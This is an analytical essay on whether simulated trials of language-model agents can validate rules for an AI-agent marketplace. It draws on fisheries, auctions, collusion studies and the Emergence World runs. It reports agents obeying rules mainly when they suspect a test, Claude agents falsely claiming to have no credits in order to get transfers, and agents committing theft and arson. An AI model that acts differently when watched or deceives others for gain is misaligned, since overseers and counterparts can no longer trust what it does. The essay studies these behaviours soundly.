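Each law had to pass a trial run before a vote, and the trial run also produced a list of the law's effects for the voters. The list included the removal of an agent called Kate from the game if the law removed her at once, but not if the law deferred her removal until a future shortage.

Laws that deferred an agent's removal passed more often, and Rehm ran a controlled test to find out why. He took a real law, written by Mistral Small 4, which says roughly that once the stock falls to a certain threshold, everyone must cut their catch and any agent that can't feed itself must leave. He then varied the threshold. When it was high, the law applied immediately and the preview named the agent it would remove. When it was 10, below the current stock, the preview showed no removal. For comparison, he wrote versions that helped the struggling agent instead of removing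 it. Agents built on all eight models cast almost 2,400 ballots on these laws.

| What the ballot showed | Approval when the law removes the agent | Approval when the law helps the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The effect now, with the agent's name | 8.3% | 60.1% |
| No immediate effect | 54.7% | 63.0% |
| No immediate effect, plus a line naming the agent it would later remove | 32.6% | not tested |

Many voters knew that the law they were approving could remove agents. Every ballot stated this, in either a summary or the full code, and about two-thirds of voters who saw the summary mentioned the removal in their own explanations. But the deferred ballots had no entry for removal in the list of effects.

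Part of the gap between 8 and 55 percent also reflects a real difference between the laws. A voter could reasonably oppose removing somebody today but accept removing somebody in a future emergency that may never come. The last row of the table helps separate these explanations because it concerns the same deferred law. Adding one true sentence about whom the law would remove lowered approval by 22 points. In a follow-up, most of this drop came from agents voting on their own removal. Their approval fell from 54 to 15 percent when the ballot named them, while approval of removing somebody else fell only from 56 to 51 percent.

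Effects that the previews left out sometimes occurred later. Across all versions of the game, communities enacted 66 laws that could remove agents but whose previews showed no removals. In 24 of these cases, the community later removed a member, though not necessarily under that law.

Here a test before adoption missed an effect that came later, which is a small example of the sceptic's point. The software could easily narrow this gap by running each law on several invented states as well as the present one, for example with stocks of 70, 40 and 10 fish, and listing the effects in each. This would take almost no time because the laws are code. It would show what a law does in a crisis, but not whether agents living under that law would cause the crisis.

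### Whether rules or models matter more

Chupilkin reports that changing the rules altered outcomes about as much as large differences between models do, and Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru say that, below saturation, structure matters more than the model. *Emergence World* seems to support the opposite conclusion. Its five communities started with the same rules, roles and resources, but their outcomes ranged from stable deliberative government to the death of every agent.

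These findings don't contradict each other, because the experiments varied different things.

| Experiment | Rule sets compared | Models or line-ups compared |
|---|---|---|
| GovSim | 1 | 15 |
| *Emergence World* | 1 | 5 |
| *Institutional AI* | 3 | 6 |
| Chupilkin | 5 | 4 |
| Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru | 3 | 6 |
| Rehm, main comparison | 2 | 8 |

*Emergence World* refutes the idea that a good constitution produces the same community regardless of which models it governs. But because the experiment tested only one set of rules, it can't show how much rules matter, or whether a different constitution would have saved the communities that died.

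Experiments that vary both rules and models can compare their effects, but there is no general answer to which matters more, because the result depends on the particular rules and models tested. If Chupilkin had tested only posted offers and posted bids, which average 66.5 and 66.2, he would have concluded that rules hardly matter. If he had tested only GPT-5 mini and Gemini, which average 72.7 and 68.8 over the five rules, he might have thought that the choice of model hardly matters.

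The more useful result in his table is that a rule's effect seems to depend on the model. If rules and models had separate effects, adding them to the overall average would predict each entry. The overall average is 69.8 percent of the possible gain. The double auction averages 1.7 points above that and Gemini 1 point below, so Gemini in the double auction should achieve about 70.5 percent. It achieved 35.2. The same method predicts about 55 percent for Gemini in bargaining, where it achieved 81. Across all twenty entries, average differences between rules account for about 32 percent of the variation (measured by squared distances from the overall average), and average differences between models for about 22 percent. The remaining 46 percent comes from particular combinations, though some of that is chance, because each entry rests on only ten markets.

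Chupilkin similarly concludes that researchers should judge the "model-institution pair", and Rehm's table supports this. When one agent could legislate alone, Qwen 3.5 122B went from no successes to four out of five in the fatal game, but six of the other models did no better. The treasury rescued Qwen 3.5 Flash every time but never rescued GPT-5.4 Mini.

The models' influence may depend on how much the rules leave them to decide. In the collusion experiment, the average scores of the six line-ups were 1.2 points apart under the declared ban and about 0.5 apart under enforced sanctions. Chupilkin's call market matches buyers with sellers for the agents, and three of his four models achieved more than 90 percent there. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached only 64 percent, so the agents weren't interchangeable even with the matching done for them. Most of the requirements on agents in *Emergence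 World*, including not to steal, were declared rules, which left the agents a great deal to decide.

### Rules for a particular population

The company can validate a rule set apart from any population of agents only where the result doesn't depend on what agents choose to do, as with the proof that no balance becomes negative. For almost everything else it wants to know, including whether sellers collude and whether buyers find what they need, the evidence is about a rule set and a population together.

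A population's behavior can also depend on its agents' instructions, not only on their models. Rehm asked agents to vote on a fixed law that removed one member, in 5,760 ballots, and varied a short note at the top of the prompt. In the version with too few fish, agents with no note voted for their own removal 34 percent of the time. That rose to 91 percent with a note praising sacrifice for the community and fell to 2.5 percent with a note telling them to put their own survival first. The note praising sacrifice also said that the community's survival would be the reward, so a milder wording would probably have a smaller effect. The models, the law and the lake were the same in all three cases. In the marketplace, each owner writes its agent's instructions, and a seller has little reason to include a note about sacrifice.

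Another gap is that each market in Chupilkin's experiment and each fishery in Rehm's ran on a single model, while the marketplace will have many. *Institutional AI* tested mixed pairs and found that they behaved much like pairs of the same model. GovSim's test with a selfish newcomer suggests that differences in goals could matter more than differences in models.

Simulation can still help a company choose between drafts, because the company can test each draft on several populations and look at the worst result as well as the average. In Chupilkin's table, the call market has the highest average, and its worst result, 63.8 percent, is also better than the worst result of any other rule. A company that did not know which of these four models its users would bring could still prefer the call market. In the double auction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did 18 points better than in the call market, but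 Gemini achieved only 35 percent. Short trials therefore provide some evidence for one rule set over another, at least when the rules are as different as these.

It is harder to say how far such a result extends to models outside the test. *Institutional AI* notes that enforced sanctions did better in all six line-ups. If sanctions made no difference, all six would change in the same direction only about 3 percent of the time. But the line-ups contain just three models in different pairings, so they aren't six independent pieces of evidence. With three independent cases, the chance would be 25 percent. A fourth model might respond to fines differently, and new models arrive quickly. The Claude version in Chupilkin's experiment dates from September 2025, almost a year before he published.

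The company could write this limit into its rules by admitting only agents built on models it has tested and repeating the tests whenever a provider releases a new version. That would keep the models in the marketplace close to those in the trial, but owners could still change their agents' instructions at any time.

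## Whether a simulated result can be trusted

The agents in a simulated community can represent either people or other AI agents. Researchers who want to know how a rumour spreads through a town may have language models play the townspeople. The marketplace company instead tries its rules on trading agents that represent other AI agents. Much of the criticism of simulation concerns the first use, because a model may behave quite unlike the townsperson it plays, and rerunning the simulation does not correct this.

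The company can avoid this problem by running its trial on the models it expects buyers and sellers to use. Claude Sonnet 4.5's poor trading in Chupilkin's call market, for example, was the behaviour of a possible participant rather than a bad imitation of a human trader.

A trial market usually has a few products and a short menu of actions, while agents in a real one may also search the web, write to each other or open accounts elsewhere. An agent might trade the same way with worthless trial credits as with real money, but an owner who is losing real money will rewrite the agent's instructions. The trial may have ten agents and the marketplace a thousand, and the company has to guess which models those agents will use and in what proportions. A provider may also replace one of those models a week after the trial ends.

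### An audit of 576 simulations

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) audits 576 simulation studies from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. PIMMUR is an acronym for six criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ from each other, for example in background or values | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents do, not to a summary that the researcher wrote | 92.6% |
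| Memory | Agents carry what they have learned from one round to the next | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | Instructions don't push agents towards the result under study | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Agents can't tell what the experiment is about | 37.7% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data on real people, not only with a theory | 36.1% |

At least 91.1 percent of the studies failed one or more criteria, and only 14 studies clearly met all six. The auditors left out cases where a paper didn't report enough to judge. They regard the percentages in the table as upper bounds, because a study that doesn't describe a safeguard may well lack it.

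The 91.1 percent is approximate because some of the judgments behind it are debatable. Six language models judged whether each study's instructions steered its agents. GPT-5.6 found no steering in 28 percent of the studies, while Gemini 3.7 found none in 73 percent. On average, the models agreed only moderately with human judges.

The auditors also reproduced five published experiments with repaired designs. One concerns the psychologist Fritz Heider's theory of social balance, which holds that people avoid unbalanced triangles of friends and enemies. A triangle is unbalanced if one person is friends with two people who are enemies of each other. In the version the experiment used, a triangle is balanced if all three people are friends, two friends share an enemy, or all three are enemies.

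In the original design, each agent received a list of who liked whom and had to say whether its new opinion of another agent was positive or negative. Over 640 runs, 60.7 percent of the triangles were balanced. In the repaired design, the agents had personalities and had to work out the relationships from a group conversation, and the share fell to 34.4 percent. Agents in the original design often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning. In the repaired design, an agent with two friends who were enemies typically remarked on the problem and kept both friends.

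The auditors conclude that the models had been acting out a theory they recognized. This is plausible, but the repair changed other things too. An agent that doesn't notice the hostility between its two friends has no reason to choose between them, so some of the fall may come from lost information. The repaired design also replaced positive-or-negative answers with descriptions that software then scored. The model, Llama 3 70B, is old. The replication does show that a striking collective result could depend on how the researcher presented the situation. In the experiment on how social networks grow, however, the original pattern remained after the repair.

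### Which criteria matter when the claim is about agents

The auditors apply their criteria to claims about human society and exempt studies of how a particular group of AI agents behaves. Still, a company that tests rules on agents has reason to use most of these criteria in modified form.

Comparing the results with data on people is no longer necessary. The equivalent check would be to compare them with records from real agent marketplaces, which hardly exist yet. The company doesn't need to simulate varied human personalities either, but it does need the mix of models and owners' instructions that it expects. If all its sellers were going to use one model with the same instructions, the trial should use identical copies. The agents should also have whatever memory they will have in the marketplace.

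The requirement that agents really interact applies almost unchanged. Many studies fail it by telling a single agent that ten others chose option A. In Baumann and Starnini's simulations, such counts were enough to predict what a whole network would do, because the agents' choices depended on little else. But in a market where agents bargain, nobody knows beforehand which summary of the others' behaviour would be enough.

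The instructions given to agents can steer the result of any trial of rules. In a study of fake news, researchers had told agents to show confirmation bias and then reported that false beliefs spread. When the auditors removed that instruction, the share of agents who ended up believing the news fell from 56.1 to 32.8 percent. The advice in the collusion experiment's notices raises a similar worry. But if the real marketplace will send the same notices, they are part of the rules and belong in the trial. The company has to remove only the hints that agents won't receive in the real marketplace.

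### When agents can tell that they are in a test

The auditors measured awareness by showing six current models the instructions from each study and asking what the simulation was about and what outcome its designers expected. The models identified the experiment in 65.2 percent of cases. In a pilot on 39 papers with older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 4, the figure was 50.8 percent. The two sets of papers differ, so better models may not explain the whole increase.

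A study passed if fewer than three of the six models recognized it. Among studies of public goods and common-pool resources, which include simulated fisheries, only 10.5 percent passed (2 of the 19 that reported enough to judge). Among studies of markets and prices, 36.7 percent passed. These figures measure whether a model recognizes a study when asked directly. They don't show whether it recognizes the study during a run or acts differently as a result.

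An agent may comply with a rule only while it believes it is being tested. This could lead the company to choose the wrong draft if, for example, it compares a declared rule against cheating with an enforced one and the agents suspect a test in nine of ten trial deals.

| | Declared rule | Enforced rule |
|---|---|---|
| Violations when the agent suspects a test | 2% | 5% |
| Violations when it doesn't | 20% | 5% |
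| Violations the company sees in the trial | 3.8% | 5% |

The declared rule looks better in the trial but allows four times as many violations in the marketplace. Trial results are more likely to be wrong for a declared rule than for a fine, because a declared rule works only if agents choose to obey it, while a fine costs an agent the same whatever it believes.

An agent may also break a rule in a trial that it would follow in real use, either because it takes the trial for a game in which nobody gets hurt or because it knows the textbook solution and plays that. Human subjects do something similar. In an experiment the auditors cite, economics students were more likely than others to reach the outcome that theory predicts. A bad result in a recognizable test is therefore not necessarily more reliable than a good one.

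The trial misleads only if agents believe something there that they won't believe in the marketplace. If agents behave well in the trial because they think they're being watched, that isn't a problem when the marketplace also records every deal and tells them so, because the company wants them to behave the same way there.

It is hard to keep agents from recognizing a test. The auditors recommend open requests over questions that reveal the purpose, so a researcher would ask an agent to describe its opinion of another agent, not to pick "positive" or "negative". They also suggest models trained only on old texts, which contain nothing about later experiments, but this doesn't help a company that has to test the models its customers will bring. The company could run its trial twice, adding a line to the instructions in the second run that says it is a test. If violations fall, believing they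 are being tested changes how the agents behave, and the first run may overstate compliance too. If violations stay the same, the result is harder to interpret, because the agents may have suspected a test in both runs.

### How far small changes move a result

A robustness audit repeats a simulation with changes to its design or presentation and checks whether the conclusion still holds. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which two agents play ten rounds. In each round, both agents earn 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0.

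Each agent's instructions described it as strategic and intent on maximizing its payoff. Ye and colleagues varied only the format of this description, writing it as a paragraph, a descriptive list or a table. With GPT-5.2, agents cooperated in 98.2 percent of moves when the description was a paragraph and in 23.0 percent when it was a list. In separate runs, the researchers changed how the instructions framed the game and how the record of earlier rounds was presented. The next table gives the largest difference in cooperation that each kind of change produced, in percentage points, with 30 runs per version.

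| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the agent's description | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Framing of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Presentation of past rounds | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

Chance could explain Gemini's result for framing and every result in the last row except GPT-5.2's. But in three of the models, the effect of format is too large to dismiss as chance. A researcher who had tested only DeepSeek would have thought the simulation fairly stable.

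Switching GPT-5.2's instructions from the paragraph to the list moved its cooperation by 75.2 points when two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, but by 27.1 points on average against four simple programmed opponents. One likely reason is that each agent reacts to the other's defections. The effect was also larger between two agents for Claude and Gemini, but smaller for DeepSeek. The company therefore can't find out how sensitive a community is to the wording of its instructions by changing them for one agent at a time.

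A simulation also has to measure the right thing. Ye and colleagues simulated a social network of 100 agents and changed each agent's description from a list to prose. In matched runs, GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action, such as replying or staying silent, 99.7 percent of the time, but chose the same target only 55.1 percent of the time. In a marketplace, a similar change could affect who buys from whom without changing the number of sales.

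Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose a standard for such audits in a companion paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*. Before running anything, researchers state their claim, the changes they will make and how they will decide whether the claim still holds. They also sort the changes into two groups. Some affect real features of the situation, such as who knows whom in a network, and a result that depends on these features holds only under those conditions. Others, such as turning a paragraph of description into a list, shouldn't matter to the claim, and a result that depends on them is probably a product of the implementation.

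For the marketplace, some changes move from the second group to the first. Real owners will write their agents' instructions in different formats, including paragraphs, lists and tables. If a rule against cheating works only on agents whose owners write in paragraphs, the weakness is in the rule rather than the simulation. But the company controls the wording of the rules, so it can pick whichever wording does best, as long as it then uses exactly that wording.

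### Comparing drafts when the details matter

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, found that whether rules can be compared despite this much sensitivity depends on how large a difference one is looking for. In their main reliability test, four agents play a game for up to ten periods. Each period, every agent receives 20 credits and decides how many to put into a shared project. Each credit contributed returns 0.4 to every member, so the group receives 1.6 in total but the contributor loses 0.6 overall. Agents can also pay to punish each other.

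The "rules" here are sentences about an agent's own tendencies, such as taking whatever option leaves it the most credits, not laws of the community. Liu and colleagues tested five such sentences, each in 26 wordings, on four models. For 268 combinations of model and wording, they compared every run with a matching run that had the same model and background text but not the sentence.

Without any added sentence, agents contributed in 84.8 percent of their decisions. Adding a sentence about keeping the most credits lowered this by 78.6 percentage points, and all 26 wordings of it lowered contributions. A sentence about disliking to end up with less than the others had almost no effect on average, but half of its wordings raised contributions and half lowered them. A sentence about matching what others are likely to give raised contributions by 12 points when placed at the end of an agent's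 profile, but by only about 4 near the beginning.

Liu and colleagues drew smaller samples from their 268 combinations to see how many were needed for the conclusions to settle. Every sample of eight combinations identified the strongest sentence, but only 80.4 percent of samples of 40 agreed with the full set about all five sentences. Agreement with the full set doesn't show that the conclusions are true, and the strongest sentence was unusually easy to find. The results still suggest that the company could quickly identify a very good or very bad draft, but might not be able to tell two similar drafts apart even after hundreds of runs.

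The design also saves money. If the company considered four models, three formats and five wordings, there would be 60 combinations, and testing each one 30 times under each draft would take 3,600 runs. It could instead pick 40 combinations at random and run both drafts once on each, which takes 80 runs. That would be too few to measure how each model responds, but it might be enough to see whether one draft is much better overall.

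When Liu and colleagues told agents to maximize their earnings, contributions were close to zero from the start, so no added sentence could have lowered them much further. Similarly, a trial can't show whether a rule prevents cheating if nobody cheats without it. In another test, a sentence about being willing to spend credits to make a point added 15.6 acts of punishment per run to the usual 6.7, but agents contributed slightly less often, so a company that counted only punishments would have thought the community was policing itself successfully.

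### Exploring is easier than certifying

Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, defend simulation with language models for exploration. They accept it as a way to form hypotheses if a simulated pattern holds across random starts, reworded prompts and different models, and if some observation could prove the hypothesis wrong. For claims about causes, they want the language model confined to a limited part of a conventional simulation whose workings researchers can inspect. They think current methods cannot support exact predictions, such as the size of a policy's effect.

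When simulated agents represent people, an unrealistic agent makes every result that depends on it unreliable. The case for using simulation to explore is stronger when the agents represent AI agents. Suppose a simulated seller discovers that it can evade a fine by closing its account before the fine is due. The company running the marketplace can read its own code and confirm that the loophole exists. It then doesn't matter whether the trial was realistic or whether the agent suspected a test, because the evidence is in the code.

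Comparing two drafts of the rules requires more of a simulation. Both trials share its unrealistic features, so some of the resulting errors cancel out. Errors that favour one draft don't. For example, agents that suspect a test can obey a declared rule more than they otherwise would, which favours a draft that relies on declared rules.

Certifying a draft is even harder, because the company would need to know how often things go wrong in the real marketplace. If 100 simulated marketplaces run without a collapse, the collapse rate could still be 3 percent, since at that rate 100 runs would all avoid collapse about 5 percent of the time (0.97^100). The 3 percent limit applies only to marketplaces like the simulated ones, over periods no longer than the runs. Taillandier and colleagues also warn of "physics washing", where a rigorous simulated environment lends credibility to agents whose behaviour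 nobody has checked. For example, the company's trial could copy its payment system perfectly but use owners' instructions that an employee quickly made up.

In their companion paper, Ye and colleagues likewise say that how strong an audit must be depends on the claim it supports. A study that only suggests an idea should at least show that its result isn't an accident of one prompt, one random start or one model. A study that explains why something happens needs more checks, and one that guides policy needs the most. They acknowledge that no study can vary everything, so they advise testing the details most likely to affect the claim and reporting which remain untested. Choosing the rules of a marketplace is a policy decision, so a trial that looks adequate as research may be too weak for the company's purpose.

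### What a trial should show before it counts for a rule set

1. The agents run on the models that the company will admit, with instructions in the different styles that owners are likely to use. Format alone moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75 points and DeepSeek's by fewer than 8.
2. The problem occurs when the rule is absent. Liu and colleagues could not have measured a fall in contributions that were already near zero.
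3. Agents receive no hints that the marketplace won't also give them. Removing one instruction cut belief in fake news from 56 to 33 percent.
4. The company has checked whether agents recognize the trial and whether telling them about it changes what they do. Current models identified about two-thirds of the experiments in the audit.
5. The better draft stays ahead when the company changes the background text and the order of the instructions. One sentence lost two-thirds of its effect when it moved to a different place in the profile.
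6. The outcome improves, and not only the behaviour that the rule names. More punishment did not make agents contribute more often.
7. The company wrote down beforehand which result would make it reject the draft. Taillandier and colleagues ask that even exploratory work be open to being proved wrong.

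## What short tests miss

A trial can meet all seven conditions and still end too soon. The markets and fisheries described so far lasted at most a dozen or so rounds, so they can't show whether a community changes after weeks under the same rules. *Emergence World* ran its communities for 15 days of real time, and compares this with Smallville, a simulated town from Stanford that covered one to seven simulated days, and Project Sid, a society of agents in the game Minecraft that ran for four hours.

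### Five worlds for fifteen days

Each of the five worlds had the same town of more than 40 locations and ten agents in the same ten roles. The agents had over 120 tools and kept memories, diaries and notes about one another from day to day. They lost energy constantly and died if it reached zero. Recharging cost credits. Every agent started with three and could earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who voted on who deserved a grant. Four worlds ran on one model each. The fifth had two Claude, two GPT-5-mini, three Grok and three Gemini agents.

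| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Verified deceptions | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 | Moderate number of votes, 55–85% in favour |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 | A few proposals before the agents died |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 | No votes |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 12 | Most active of the five, only about half in favour |

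"Crimes" are successful punches, thefts and arsons. The totals come from the company's post on *Emergence World*, and not all of them match the research paper. In the paper, the crimes of the mixed world's agents add up to 237, which is 115 fewer than in the post. The paper gives one agent's arsons as 28 in one place and 56 in another, but that would explain only 28 of the 115.

The worlds failed in different ways. In the Grok world, one agent punched another within hours of the start, the victim hit back at once, and a theft followed within 90 minutes. The GPT-5-mini agents hardly harmed each other, but they did too little to stay alive, and all died within seven days. All ten agents in the Gemini world survived, but crime was still rising at the end.

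The Claude world had no crimes but the most verified deceptions. Typically, an agent that still had credits told one neighbour after another that it had none and would shut down unless somebody sent it a credit. The researchers had a language model flag suspicious actions and then checked each flag against the record of credits. They set aside 11 further flags from two experiments in which agents deliberately spread false claims to see how the others would react. The flag counts exaggerate the number of separate lies, because telling the same lie to five neighbours produces five flags. All 29 flags in the Claude world came from about six episodes.

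### What a week would have shown

The dates of the flags show what a shorter run would have missed. The next table gives the running total of flags of every kind, including crimes. These counts are from before the researchers checked them, so they include failed attempts and some mistakes.

| World | By day 7 | By day 9 | By the last day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Gemini | 249 | 399 | 1,018 |
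| Grok | 414 | 414 | 414 |
| GPT-5-mini | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Mixed | 127 | 205 | 600 |

The Claude world's first flags came on day 10. Someone who stopped after a week would have reported a community without crimes or lies. The late start is probably not chance. The records cover 17 calendar dates, and if six episodes fell on random dates, all six would come after day 9 only about 1 percent of the time. But the episodes may have influenced one another, and striking patterns are easy to find after the fact. Technical failures also left up to 200 of the Claude world's actions unchecked, so an earlier lie may have been missed.

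The designers are more optimistic. They say that the worlds had visibly diverged within the first week and that their final outcomes were "essentially fixed by then", so it should be possible to build early warnings from short runs. Much of this is right, since by day 7 the Grok and GPT-5-mini communities had already failed and the gap in crime between Gemini and Claude was obvious. After a one-week trial, the marketplace company would have known to reject two of the five populations.

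The mixed world is harder to fit to this claim. By day 7 it had half as many flags as the Gemini world, so anyone who took crime as a warning of collapse would have worried more about the Gemini world. But no agents died there, while seven died in the mixed world around day 11, according to the company. The designers define a collapse as the loss of more than half of the agents. The mixed world meets this definition, though they put it in a separate category for complex cases. They also chose the categories after seeing the full runs. A fair test of early warning would require someone to record a forecast on day 7 of a new run and later compare it with the outcome. In its post, the company is less hopeful than the paper, warning that communities can break down too suddenly for anyone to intervene.

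### The same models among other models

Some models behaved differently in the mixed world. The table gives the number of violations per 100 actions.

| Model | In a world of its own | In the mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude | 0 | 0.04 |

The Grok agents changed the most. The designers think more peaceful neighbours restrained them. Ten Grok agents may also have kept provoking each other into revenge, while three Grok agents among seven others had fewer agents to do this with.

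The figure for Claude comes from one agent, Kade, whose role was to take risks that others avoid. A Gemini agent called Flora repeatedly set fire to buildings and had burned Kade's home twice by day 10. Kade then threatened Flora, mentioning the fires, and stole from it twice. These were the only violations by Claude agents in 8,168 actions.

Kade committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the Claude world. That alone proves little, because an agent with Kade's violation rate from the mixed world would go that long without a violation about a quarter of the time. But the other nine Claude agents in the Claude world committed no crimes either, and Kade gave the fires as its reason for its violations in the mixed world, so Flora's arson is the most likely explanation for the difference.

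A company that tested Claude agents only with each other would have missed this, however long the test ran. In the mixed population, it appeared on day 10, when Kade reacted to two burned homes. A tester could have tried to trigger the same reaction on the first morning by burning Kade's home.

### How much these runs can support

The published figures come from a single run of each world. Emergence AI reports that the overall behaviour was consistent across its other runs, but does not report how much the numbers varied. The company used cheaper models to save money, and it acknowledges that the best models from the same providers might behave differently.

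The instructions also encouraged crime. Agents had a need called Influence, and their prompt suggested punching or intimidating others to satisfy it, while adding that violence is criminal. The "conflict mediator" was told to create conflict, with physical confrontations if necessary, and the "intel specialist" was told to take what it could. Nobody would write such roles for sellers in a marketplace, so the crime totals are a poor guide to how often sellers would cheat. Comparisons between the worlds are more reliable because they all had the same roles.

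Emergence AI may also gain if customers think that short tests are inadequate. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Angelo, 2026) describes it as a startup that serves enterprises, and the company argues in its own post that future agent systems need formally verified safety architectures. The company has released the prompts and logs, so other researchers can check its claims.

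These runs therefore show that some problems can appear after a week. They can't show how often this happens, which takes many more runs.

### What a clean trial rules out

The 3 percent limit for 100 clean runs follows from a general rule. If *n* independent trial marketplaces each run for 15 days without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the chance of failure per run is the *p* for which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. This is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

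To turn this into a yearly risk, the company has to make an assumption about the hazard rate, the simplest being that it stays constant. A year contains a little over 24 periods of 15 days, and the marketplace has to survive all of them.

| Clean 15-day runs | Highest risk per 15 days not ruled out | Highest risk per year not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 97% |
| 100 | 3% | 52% |
| 300 | 1% | 22% |
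| 1,420 | 0.2% | 5% |

After twenty clean runs, the chance that the marketplace fails within a year could still be as high as 97 percent. This is an upper limit, so the true risk may be far lower. To show that the yearly risk is below 5 percent, the company would need about 1,420 clean runs, or 58 years of community life in total.

If the hazard rate is constant, the strength of the evidence depends only on the total years observed, so 58 marketplaces that each run for one year without failing are as good evidence as one that runs for 58 years. This is a problem for sceptics who assume that long use would validate a rule set, because one marketplace that runs for a year without failing could still have a yearly failure risk as high as 95 percent. It would have to run for 58 years without failing to lower that limit to 5 percent, and few marketplaces need rules for that long.

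The runs also have to be independent. If agents in the trial can't open a second account, none of the 1,420 runs will reveal a fraud that requires one.

Engineers met the same limit in software for aircraft and nuclear reactors. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testing one copy would take more than a million years, on average, to produce a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that engineers can justify only fairly modest claims. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability by such testing.

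Repairing each fault and projecting the improvement forward may not spare the company long testing. Butler and Finelli made such a projection with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. At that rate, the program would have needed 23 repairs to meet the aviation standard, and the last fault would have been so rare that finding it would have taken about 340,000 years.

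A marketplace can accept far more risk than an aircraft, so it needs far less testing. Simulating 58 years of activity would be expensive but possible, whereas simulating a million years would be infeasible.

### Risks that change with age

All these figures assume a constant hazard rate. Butler and Finelli made a similar assumption, and noted that a system whose failure rate changes over time would need even more testing. If the company has established a risk of 1 percent for the first 15 days, the risk for the first year depends heavily on the hazard rate after day 15.

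| Hazard rate | Risk in the first 15 days | Risk in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Falls with the square root of age | 1% | 5% |
| Stays constant | 1% | 22% |
| Rises in proportion to age | 1% | 99.7% |

Short tests can't detect failures that only occur after the tests end, no matter how many are run. For example, a community of agents that can't fail before day 30 will pass every 15-day trial.

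Older communities could be more or less likely to fail than new ones. Badly matched populations may fail in their first days, as the Grok agents did, leaving the sturdier communities. But older communities may also have more rules that contradict each other and more agents with grievances.

Researchers disagree about this even for single agents. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that an agent's hazard rate, its chance of failing at the next step if it hasn't failed yet, is constant throughout a task. Any step of a long task can end the attempt, so with a constant hazard rate an agent would have a half-life, like a radioactive atom. After later analyses, Ord concluded that the hazard rate probably falls as a task goes on.

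Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that the data cannot support this conclusion because they combine tasks of different difficulty. The same mistake is easy to make with communities. Suppose 100 fragile communities each have a 20 percent chance of failing every month, and 100 sturdy ones each have a 1 percent chance. In the first month, about 21 of the 200 fail, or 10.5 percent. After a year, about 7 fragile and 89 sturdy communities remain, and only 2.4 percent of them fail in the next month. The group's hazard rate has fallen by about three-quarters, although no community has become safer. A group's hazard rate can even fall while the risk in each community rises.

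Zhao proposes running the same task more than once. Suppose half of all attempts at a group of tasks succeed. If the agent has a 50% chance of success on every task, two attempts at the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time. If it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, both attempts will succeed half of the time. How often the attempts agree therefore shows how much the tasks differ, which helps separate those differences from changes within a task.

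Zhao applied this method to data from METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete. For five leading models in an older dataset, the results counted against a hazard rate that stays constant or falls on average. In a newer dataset, the result depended on how METR had determined how long people need for each task. The method also relies on assumptions that can't be tested with the data. The company therefore can't assume that a marketplace gets safer with age.

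The company can at least look for changes during its own trial. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a standard method from medicine to estimate a hazard rate for each step, dividing the number of agents that fail at that step by the number that reached it. An agent that completes the last step without failing is counted as surviving that long, not as never failing. The company could do the same for each day of its trial, counting whole marketplaces instead of agents. A rise in the failure rate between day 1 and day 15 would be a strong warning, but if there were no rise, the company still wouldn't know what the rate would be on day 100.

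### Running the clock faster

One reply to the sceptic is that a simulated year need not take a year to run. In the Claude world, Kade took 1,826 actions in 15 days, or about one every 12 minutes. If each action took ten seconds and the simulation skipped the time in between, those 15 days would take about five hours to run, and a year would take about five days. The company could then run 58 simulated marketplaces side by side and have its 58 years in about five days.

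The company would have to pay for them, though. With ten agents per marketplace, each taking as many actions as Kade did, the total would be about 26 million actions. With a thousand agents per marketplace, it would be 2.6 billion. The company could afford more if it used cheaper models, but then the agents it tested would differ from the ones it needs to test.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about slow systems. A system that receives ten inputs a second can't run much faster in a test than in use. But if a system receives one input a month, and a tester can try one in a tenth of a second, even their extreme standard of reliability takes only 16 days to check. They also warned that somebody has to decide whether each output was correct, which can take longer than producing it. The same applies to the marketplace, where a simulated seller can post a price in seconds but an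 expert may need hours to work out whether the price was part of a cartel.

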